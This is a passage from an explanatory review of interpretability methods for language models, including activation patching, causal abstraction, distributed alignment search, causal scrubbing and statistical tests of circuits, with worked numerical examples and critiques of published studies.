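In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices matter. (Nanda funded Aitchison and Ivanova's project on Manifund.) They repeated the search for facts in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. Noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers, as Meng and colleagues had found. The peak was much less distinct when they swapped the subject instead, and the highest value with noise was two to five times the highest value with swapping.

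Zhang and Nanda also tried to rediscover the name circuit that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small. They used 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The two kinds of corruption, noise and swapping, picked out different heads. All of these heads belonged to the circuit, but the search missed much of it, including at least two of its three main name movers. Under noise, one head that normally helps the model notice the repeated name appeared to harm its performance. They suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike anything it normally processes and so disrupts the mechanism under study. They call their evidence for this tentative and do not dismiss the earlier findings. On some arithmetic problems, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise.

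The two methods have different estimands, so some of their disagreement may not be error. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum shows which activations carry the information that distinguishes them. If both prompts call for a city, the activations that indicate only that the answer is a city will be the same in both runs, so patching them will have no effect. Noise may destroy that information too, so restoring those activations can help recover the original answer.

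The choice of metric raises a similar problem. If corruption has already cut the probability of the right answer to 0.001, a component that works against that answer can lower it by at most 0.001, and a researcher will probably overlook it. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference instead. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the metric subtracts the score of the wrong answer from that of the right one. They rescale it as

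(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. A harmful component then gets a negative value. They also recommend swapping over noise, because a swapped prompt is still an ordinary sentence.

### Interactions and backup components

An indirect effect cannot always be read as a component's share of the total effect, because the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. In the invented example, the neuron's indirect effect was 0.5 and the total effect was 24. Suppose that running the changed prompt with the neuron held at its original value gives a ratio of 4. The direct effect is then 4/0.2 − 1 = 19, so the two effects sum to 19.5, not 24.

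The missing 4.5 is an interaction, because the neuron matters more when the rest of the network is also processing the changed prompt. Letting the neuron take its new value under that condition raises the ratio from 4 to 5. That is an effect of 5 on the same scale, ten times the original estimate. Both numbers are legitimate indirect effects. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* explains that a total effect can be divided in two ways, which generally disagree when treatment and mediator interact. A researcher who patches in only one direction has chosen one of these divisions, perhaps without noticing.

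Mediators also interact. When Vig and colleagues patched the neurons of GPT-2 small one at a time, the indirect effects summed to 4.0, but patching them all together gave an indirect effect of 112.3. The researchers describe the neurons as synergistic.

Part of that gap may come from the scale of measurement. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 5%, whatever the others did, their separate effects would sum to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by 1.05¹⁰⁰, an effect of about 130. The same neurons would show no interaction on a logarithmic scale, and the logit difference is the logarithm of this kind of ratio. Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to other metrics, so scale may not explain everything. For attention heads, whose effects were much smaller, the sum of the separate effects came within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2 they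 tested.

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it normally is, because other components may compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads that had contributed little took over the copying. Researchers at Google DeepMind found similar compensation between the layers of a larger model, and in 2023 they named it the hydra effect. In mediation terms, the removal has a direct effect that damages the answer and an indirect effect, through the backup components, that repairs it, but the output shows only the net result.

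Researchers can isolate a component's direct effect by removing it while holding later components at their original values. This stops the later components from compensating for the loss, so a developer who wants to predict what a real deletion will do needs the net effect, which includes any compensation. Backup components also mean that several different accounts of a mechanism may fit the same experiments.

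### Whether localisation helps with editing

*Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?*, a post on the website of Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory, criticizes how often people use mediation analysis to rank pathways by importance and then do nothing with the ranking. Model editing is an exception, because Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit partly based on causal tracing, and the edits worked. However, they had compared averages, and a pattern in averages may not hold for individual facts.

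Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit a fact. If it does, edits should succeed most where the tracing effect is largest. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a range of layers and how well ROME could overwrite the fact there. At the layer that ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

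The result is a little less clean than those percentages suggest. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so much of the variation explained by the choice of layer must come from the failure at the last layer. Nearly all other edits succeeded, which left little for tracing to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt.

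Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but this need not be where an edit will best change the answer. An edit at one layer may override what other layers have contributed. The same could apply to safety work, where tracing refusals to a particular layer would not establish that it is the best place to strengthen them. The evidence comes from short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so it may not carry over to other behaviours or to current systems.

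### The choice of mediator

Aspirin is an obvious mediator in Pearl's example, but a network has no equally obvious unit of analysis. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats all of interpretability as a form of mediation analysis, is mainly about this problem. In the 2024 preprint, Mueller and colleagues point out that a model that refuses requests because it represents them as toxic is more likely to behave safely in new situations than one that reacts to the mention of a demographic group.

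The preprint compares the units that researchers can patch. A whole layer is easy to patch but mixes many kinds of information. Researchers can test neurons one by one, but a layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups. Many concepts that people would recognise correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, rather than to single neurons. Researchers need an extra tool to find these directions, such as a sparse autoencoder, which finds patterns in activations without showing that the model uses them. Patching a direction can test whether the model uses it, but can also mislead by activating pathways that the model does not normally use.

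Mueller and colleagues also define the indirect effect more loosely than Pearl did. They compare a normal run with one in which the mediator takes another value, which may be its value on a different input, its average over many inputs, or zero. Pearl's definition requires the value that the mediator would take under the treatment. Setting a neuron to zero involves no treatment, so the result measures how much the output depends on that neuron, not how much of a cause's effect passes through it.

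The survey first appeared in 2024, and *Computational Linguistics* published it in March 2026. The published version still finds that most interpretability studies devise their own evaluations and share no theoretical foundations, which makes it hard to compare methods or measure progress. It recommends searching for better mediators and for standard evaluations suited to each study's purpose.

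## Causal abstraction: comparing a network with a simpler causal model

Mediation analysis can show that part of an effect passes through a component of a network, but not what that component computes. To find out, a researcher can write a simple algorithm that would solve the task, treat it as a causal model, and test whether changes inside the network have the same consequences as the matching changes in the algorithm. If they always do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The idea comes from research on when a coarse causal model can stand in for a detailed one.

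### From cholesterol to neural networks

Doctors once thought that total cholesterol helped to determine the risk of heart disease, but raising it increased the disease in some diet experiments and reduced it in others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to show how a summary can fail. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect. Temperature is a better summary, because people can predict what heating a gas will do without tracking its molecules.

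Rubenstein and colleagues, who include Zhijing Jin's supervisor Schölkopf, use two translations to define when a coarse causal model is an exact transformation of a detailed one. The first, τ, turns a detailed state into a coarse one, and the second, ω, turns a detailed intervention into a coarse one. The transformation is exact if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome with τ always gives the same result as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out in the coarse model.

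This has to hold only for an agreed list of interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with 99 voters in three groups, where voters in the same group respond the same way to two advertisements. A coarse model that keeps each group's vote total and the winner can predict the effect of running an advertisement, but it has no clear counterpart for making one particular voter vote yes.

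Beckers and Halpern thought the 2017 definition was too permissive because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω could hide a real difference between two models. They proposed a series of stricter definitions, ending with constructive abstraction, which sorts the detailed variables into separate groups and matches each group to one coarse variable. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as the strongest of their definitions and particularly useful for AI models.

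In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues at Stanford applied constructive abstraction to networks that process language. They had already been studying such networks and borrowed the theory, crediting both earlier papers. Because researchers can observe everything inside a network, Geiger and colleagues see the hard part as finding simple regularities among many irrelevant details.

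### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network reads three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two and then add the third. As a causal model, this is S = x + y, followed by output = S + z. Correct answers alone cannot confirm that the network works this way, since it might add y and z first. Geiger and colleagues therefore suppose that a particular location in the network stores S, and test the guess with a swap:

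1. They run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6.
2. They run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activation at the chosen location.
3. They run the base input again, but overwrite that location with the recorded activation.
4. They make the same swap in the simple model. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and the third number is still 3, so the output is 12.

If the network also outputs 12, it behaves as though the location stores the partial sum. An unchanged output of 6 would suggest that the rest of the network doesn't use the location, 9 that the location carries only the first number, and 15 that it carries all three.

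Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. Inside the network, it is activation patching. Causal abstraction adds the fourth step, which predicts exactly what the patched network should output.

One match could be luck. The digits 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network and the simple model agree on every pair, and also pass the same test for the location that stores z, then the simple model is a constructive abstraction of the network. In symbols, with N for the network and A for the simple model, the general requirement is

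τ(N with I ← i, run on x) = A with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x)

for every input x and every intervention that sets the variables I to the values i. This is again the condition that both routes give the same result.

Real networks rarely pass such a strict test. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words such as "every" and "no". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. The researchers compared both with simple logic models that each compute one intermediate step, such as how the two sentences' objects are related. They tried all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set of examples within which the network and the logic model agreed on every swap. For almost every step, this set was sizeable for BERT and much smaller for the other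 network. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. The probes could detect the relation between the objects at nearly every location tested, but the swaps showed that only a few of those locations affected the answer as the logic model predicted.

### Searching for directions instead of neurons

The usual score is now interchange-intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction. Geiger's group introduced it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).

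A low score may only mean that the researcher tested the wrong locations. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* lists this as a clear limitation of the early work, in which someone had to guess where to test. The early work also assumed that each variable had its own set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how that assumption can fail in a network with only two hidden neurons.

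The network computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two, and it outputs "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. If the first neuron stored the first input, copying its value from a run on (1, 1) should change the output to "true". The copied value is 0.60, which brings the sum to only 1.54, so the output stays "false".

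The first input is spread across both neurons. Rotating the pair of activations back by 20 degrees separates the two inputs again. If the researcher makes the swap in the rotated coordinates and then undoes the rotation, the activations are 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the answer is "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It rotates the activations from both runs, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source run to the base run, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to the simple model's prediction, and repeats this over many pairs of runs.

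Geiger and colleagues used DAS to reach 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on two tasks. In the first, a small network judged whether w = x has the same truth value as y = z, and DAS found directions that stored the results of the two comparisons. In the second, a language model judged whether a sentence still holds after one word changes, for example from "dog" to "mammal". Here DAS found a pair of representations, one for each word, which at first looked like a single variable for whether the first word implies the second. The model had stored the information needed to compute this relation but had not yet computed it at that point. Perfect accuracy was therefore compatible with two different accounts of what the activations represented.

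### The Alpaca experiment

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. The researchers gave Alpaca a price and told it to say yes only if the price lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55. It answered correctly 85% of the time.

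They compared it with four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

- The first checks whether the price is above the lower limit, then uses the result to decide on the answer.
- The second checks the lower and upper limits separately, then combines the results.
- The third finds the midpoint of the range and measures how far the price is from it.
- The fourth stores both limits as a single range and compares the price with that.

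The two algorithms that check limits reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 85% or more, and the other two peaked at about 72%. With a random rotation in place of the learned one, the scores were about 50% for the first pair and 60% for the second. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the limits, and found that this account still held when they changed the inputs and instructions.

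Comparing the algorithms is more informative than any single score, because all four match the task's inputs and outputs equally well. Still, the learned rotation had 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and the researchers reported the best of three training runs. Testing a random rotation shows what happens without any search for a good fit, but not how much of the final score came from the search.

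### What the 2025 journal paper unified

By this time, interpretability researchers had many ways to intervene on networks but named them inconsistently. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe about ten of these methods in one mathematical language. They treat mediation analysis, for instance, as a comparison of the network with a three-variable chain of input, mediator and output. The chain is correct if the indirect effect through the mediator equals the total effect. For studies that remove a component, the simpler model has an on-off variable for whether the component is intact.

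The paper also extends the theory to a more general kind of intervention. An ordinary intervention replaces the rule that sets a neuron's value, usually with a constant, and so erases everything the neuron was storing. In the two-neuron network above, each neuron helps to store both inputs, so replacing one neuron's value affects both. Geiger and colleagues define an operation that edits the neuron's existing rule, so it can change one direction and leave the others alone. They prove when such edits behave like ordinary interventions on a new set of variables, so the theory also covers DAS.

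They also define what it means for a simple model to be approximately right. The researcher has to choose a measure of how far apart two outcomes are, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the results. Interchange-intervention accuracy counts each swap as a match or a mismatch and takes the average. The researcher could instead report the worst discrepancy, which would expose a rare failure that barely changes the average. These choices specify what statisticians call the estimand. Stating them makes two studies easier to compare, though it cannot show that either explanation is correct.

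### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research developed a related test, *Causal Scrubbing*, in 2022. Garriga-Alonso, who had come from Bayesian statistics, was one of its authors. *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which activations a researcher can replace without changing the network's behaviour. The test makes those replacements at random and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

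Causal scrubbing can test the claim that one location in the three-number addition network stores x + y. For the same input, (1, 2, 3), it replaces the activation at that location with its value on a random input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). It replaces the activation that supposedly stores z with its value on another random input that ends in 3, such as (7, 5, 3). Activations that play no part in the explanation can take their values from any input. If the explanation is right, the network still outputs 6. The full algorithm works backwards from the output and does this for every connection in the network.

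In an interchange intervention, researchers change the partial sum and check that the output changes to 12, whereas in causal scrubbing they keep the partial sum fixed and check that the output stays the same. The 2025 journal paper points out that scrubbing uses the simple model only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, and never intervenes on it. The paper therefore groups scrubbing with methods that remove parts of a network, and represents it by a simple model with a variable for whether scrubbing has taken place. A high scrubbing score is impressive only if the explanation treats much of the input as irrelevant, because an explanation that treats every detail as relevant would leave nothing to replace and pass trivially.

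Redwood used causal scrubbing on a small language model that continues repeated patterns and on a model that checks whether parentheses balance. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues say they were responding to how few people in interpretability had studied how well an explanation accounts for the behaviour in question. They describe the method in terms of resampling activations, not the theory of Rubenstein or of Beckers and Halpern. It therefore looks more like a parallel invention than an import from causality research, although the journal paper could later express it in terms of causal abstraction.

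### The dormant pathway

Aleksandar Makelov and his co-authors, including Nanda, identified a problem with patching a learned direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates it with a network that outputs its input and has three hidden neurons. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0, but if it were active, twice its value would be added to the output. The third copies the input and passes it on, so the output comes entirely from this neuron.

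With an input of 1, the neurons hold (1, 0, 1). With an input of 5, they hold (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 but patches the sum of the first two neurons to its value from the second run. To raise that sum from 1 to 5, the patch adds 2 to each of them. The neurons become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes exactly as if this direction carried the input, but only because the patch activates the second neuron, a pathway that the network never normally uses.

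Makelov's team proposed checking a direction by patching only the part of it that can affect the output. If the direction is genuine, this should work about as well as patching the whole direction. Here the first neuron doesn't affect the output, so the check patches only the second. This has no effect, because the second neuron is 0 in both runs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive explanations that researchers would want to keep. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions, but thought the examples had helped the field. Geiger is also an author of the conference version of Makelov's paper.

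*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) returns to the dispute by comparing two results from one of Makelov's tests. Patching a learned direction scored 46.7%, while patching the whole activation that contained it scored −8%. The three-neuron network shows how a part can have more effect than the whole. Copying both of the first two neurons gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Copying their sum alone raises the output by 4, and copying their difference alone lowers it by 4, so the two effects cancel when both neurons are copied.

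Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of such perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction. DAS tends to find such parts when its training objective rewards ever larger effects. In one small language model reading film reviews, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, the excess mostly disappeared when the researchers changed only the training objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input rather than maximize its effect.

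This supports Wu and colleagues' suspicion that training produces some of the illusions. It also supports Makelov's warning, because a large effect from a learned direction is weak evidence that the network normally uses that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a reporting check based on patching the whole activation, which is a fair reference because it involves no learning.

### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

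A rotation is a fairly restricted way to translate between a network and an algorithm. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general form of DAS that allows any learnable, invertible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues asked what happens if the translation, which they call an alignment map, can be arbitrarily complicated.

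They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task, under the following assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Each layer's activations differ for every input, so no information is lost.
- Each layer has some setting of its activations that would produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

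Roughly, if the activations identify the input, a powerful enough map can compute what the algorithm would do and produce activations that make the network give that answer. The network then appears to implement the algorithm, even though the map did the computation.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on a small network, using the earlier task of comparing w = x with y = z. They tried three kinds of map: one that left the neurons as they were, a linear one like the rotation in DAS, and a flexible non-linear one. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as in Geiger and colleagues' original experiments. With non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers had depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy in untrained networks with random weights.

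They found the same in language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences with the correct one of two names, similar to the task Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The simple algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights. These maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, although neither model could do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map reached nearly 100% accuracy at every stage of training.

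The results have limits, some of which Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and they compare it to an extreme form of overfitting. One algorithm for the comparison task, which only stores the first item, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They think their non-linear map was too small for it. In the name task, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but did badly on names that had not appeared in training. A map that had captured how the network handles names in general should have worked on these too.

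Testing on unfamiliar inputs is therefore one way to restrict what counts as a good alignment. Another is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues recommend if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. In their experiments, the scores of linear maps followed the language model's ability more closely during training, but they admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps on that basis. Without such a reason, they suggest weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had already debated this trade-off for probes without settling it.

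Even a perfect score from an acceptable map may not identify a unique algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the finding that several algorithms can align with the same network, a failure of identifiability. Linear maps are not a complete safeguard either. They sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too may learn part of the task. Makelov's dormant pathway also requires only a single linear direction. A study that uses DAS still needs to compare the learned direction with the whole activation and test it on inputs unlike the training data.

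## Testing circuits and explanations against random alternatives

A faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 0.2 for the circuit that completes sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small, but whether this is good depends on how other circuits in the same network would have scored. A researcher can compare the circuit with random circuits from the same network, or run a method on a network with random weights to see whether it finds equally convincing explanations there. Such checks are needed because flexible maps can align an algorithm even with untrained models, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

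### Three tests of an ideal circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024), which Claudia Shi led in Blei's group at Columbia, turned the usual claims about circuits into hypothesis tests. It starts from the idea that a language model performs each task with a small part of its network, called a circuit. An ideal circuit would do the task as well as the full model and contain nothing unnecessary, and the model would be unable to do the task without it.

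Shi and colleagues treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward modules, and its edges carry the output of one node to later ones. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the input to the output. To run a circuit alone, the researchers must still send values along the edges outside it, so they use either zeros or the activations from a similar prompt, for example one in which a war began in 1901 instead of 1973.

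**Equivalence.** The researchers score the circuit and the full model on the same inputs. The null hypothesis is that each is about equally likely to beat the other:

|P(Δ > 0) − ½| < ε,

where Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's and ε is a tolerance, here 0.1. The circuit should therefore win on 40% to 60% of inputs. The test statistic is the distance between the observed share of wins and one half, and its p-value comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of wins. A small p-value means that the circuit and the model are not equivalent.

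In the independence test, the researchers knock out the circuit and run the rest of the network. The null hypothesis is that the remainder's scores are independent of the full model's scores on the same inputs, as they should be if the circuit alone performs the task. The test statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect nonlinear relationships. To get a p-value, the researchers shuffle the model's scores among the inputs many times, which destroys any relationship, and count how often the shuffled scores give a higher value than the real ones. A small p-value means that the rest of the network still contains information relevant to the task.

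The minimality test checks whether an edge in a circuit is necessary. The researchers remove the edge and measure the average change in the circuit's score. To learn how much change an unnecessary edge causes, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure the change again. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. The null hypothesis is that the tested edge matters more than 90% of the added edges do, and the test statistic is the share of added edges whose removal changes the score less. A small p-value is evidence that the edge is unnecessary.

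A circuit fails the minimality test if it has even one unnecessary edge, so Shi and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction for the number of edges they test. In most studies this correction makes it harder for researchers to claim a discovery, but here the discovery would be an unnecessary edge, so the correction makes the circuit more likely to pass.

### Results for six circuits

Two of the circuits came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a network, so the correct circuit is known. One reverses a sequence and the other calculates what proportion of the symbols so far are the letter x. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.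 Both came from very small models. The name circuit came from GPT-2 small, as did the greater-than circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs on which the circuit won) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass (always tied) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
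| Tracr, proportion | Pass (always tied) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

A pass here means that the researchers did not reject the null hypothesis. The caption of the paper's results table defines a tick as a rejected null, but this must be a slip. The induction circuit has a tick for independence despite a p-value of 0.669, and the appendix counts retaining the null as passing.

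The paper is also inconsistent about the docstring circuit. The main text calls it minimal, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the added edges, and only the induction and Tracr circuits pass the minimality test.

The Tracr circuits pass the equivalence test by construction because they behave identically to the full model. However, the test's formula cannot handle ties. Applied literally, it would reject a perfect copy, because a circuit that always ties with the full model wins on 0% of inputs.

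Shi and colleagues used the failures on minimality to prune the circuits in GPT-2 small, removing the least important edges first. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the name circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

### Comparisons with random circuits

Few circuits found in real models are likely to be ideal, so Shi and colleagues added two more flexible tests. Both compare the candidate with random circuits, which they build by tracing random paths from input to output until the circuit has a chosen number of edges.

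The sufficiency test checks whether the candidate is unusually faithful. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate beats less than 90% of random circuits. Suppose that the researchers draw 100 random circuits and the candidate beats 98 of them. If its true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of at least 98 wins would be

4,950 × 0.9⁹⁸ × 0.1² + 100 × 0.9⁹⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0016 + 0.0003 + 0.00003 ≈ 0.002.

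The three terms are the chances of exactly 98, 99 and 100 wins, and 4,950 is the number of ways to choose which two comparisons the candidate loses. The p-value of 0.002 is below 0.05, so the researchers reject the null. With 95 wins the p-value would be 0.058, so the candidate needs at least 96. The conclusion applies only to random circuits of that size, built that way.

The size of the random circuits matters a great deal, because a large one may happen to contain the candidate circuit. The name and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% the size of their models. If a circuit were the whole mechanism, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only by containing it. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit did.

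The partial necessity test checks whether removing the candidate circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit. Its null hypothesis is that this happens at most 90% of the time. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they came from the whole network.

Shi and colleagues found that knocking out all of GPT-2 small did less damage than knocking out only the name circuit or the greater-than circuit. This happened when they replaced the removed activations with ones from altered prompts, but not when they used zeros, so part of the apparent damage may come from the replacement values. They conclude that the effect of a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit. Their tests show that the four circuits are far from random but fall short of the ideal.

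### Why passing an ideal test is weak evidence

In the flexible tests, the null hypothesis is unfavourable to the circuit, and a researcher needs good data to reject it. In the three ideal tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is as it should be, so the circuit passes unless the researcher finds evidence of a flaw, which is less likely in a small study.

A circuit can pass the equivalence test because the sample is too small to reveal a flaw. Suppose a circuit beats the full model on only 6 of 20 inputs. With a tolerance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.26, and the circuit passes. If it beats the model at the same rate on a larger sample, 60 of 200 inputs, the p-value is about 0.002 and it fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real flaws. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a sample of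 40 passages of text. This could mean that the rest of the network contains no information about the task, or that the sample was too small to detect it.

Regulators deal with this problem when they assess generic drugs. They assume that the generic and the original differ by more than an acceptable margin until the manufacturer produces enough data to reject that assumption. A similar test for circuits would assume that the circuit's share of wins lies outside the range of 40% to 60%. A circuit that won exactly half the time would then need roughly 70 inputs to pass, so circuits could no longer pass just because a study was small.

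### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found parts of its brain that appeared to respond, because they tested a large number of small brain volumes without correcting for multiple comparisons.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has similar problems. In their version of the salmon experiment, they gave BERT random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They averaged each sentence's activations and found the directions of greatest variation. Several of these directions correlated with sentiment, meaning whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen, although the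 network had learned nothing about films or language.

Adebayo and colleagues had used random weights in the same way in *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), which Moritz Hardt co-wrote. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, that seem to matter most to a network's prediction. The researchers showed that the maps could still look plausible after they randomised the network's weights. A map that looks much the same with or without training is poor evidence of what the network has learned.

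The revised salmon paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- **Estimation error:** the result comes from limited data, and another sample would have given a different one.
- **Misspecification:** no explanation of the permitted form fits well, for example because the researcher is looking for a single neuron and the network spreads the concept over many.
- **Non-identifiability:** several explanations fit the evidence equally well.
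- **A mismatch between the estimand and the claim:** the study measures one quantity and draws a conclusion about another, for example by taking a probe's success as proof of what the model uses.

More data of the same kind will reduce estimation error but may not help with the other three problems. Méloux and colleagues think the field's trouble comes mainly from non-identifiability, which they attribute to underspecification and overdetermination.

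### Underspecification and overdetermination

Underspecification is a shortage of evidence in which several explanations fit what the researcher has observed but would make different predictions about new cases. For example, two probes might classify the same 300 reviews correctly, one by detecting praise and the other by detecting the names of popular actors. Testing both probes on new reviews could distinguish them.

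A network is overdetermined when it has several mechanisms, each of which could produce the behaviour alone. For example, when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, backup heads took over. A researcher who finds a working mechanism in such a network may still be wrong to call it the only one.

Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X.

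Suppose a researcher tests circuits by setting everything outside them to 0. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, as do a circuit with only B and a circuit with both. Preferring the smallest circuit does not identify the right one, because A and B work equally well alone. The researcher needs another experiment, such as setting A to 1 when X is 0. The real network then outputs 1, but the output would be 0 if only B mattered. The matching experiment on B rules out the explanation that contains only A, which leaves the circuit with both.

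Méloux and colleagues generalise this by defining an interpretability task through three choices: the causal questions that an explanation should answer, the explanations that are allowed, and the measure of error. An explanation e has an average error of

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where q is a question drawn from the chosen set and D measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if only one explanation, or one set of equivalent explanations, has the lowest average error. Adding questions can remove explanations from the set that answers everything perfectly, but can never add any. In the example, the researcher knew which questions to add. In a large network, where a backup may become active only in certain contexts, finding them is an open problem.

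### Counting every explanation of a small network

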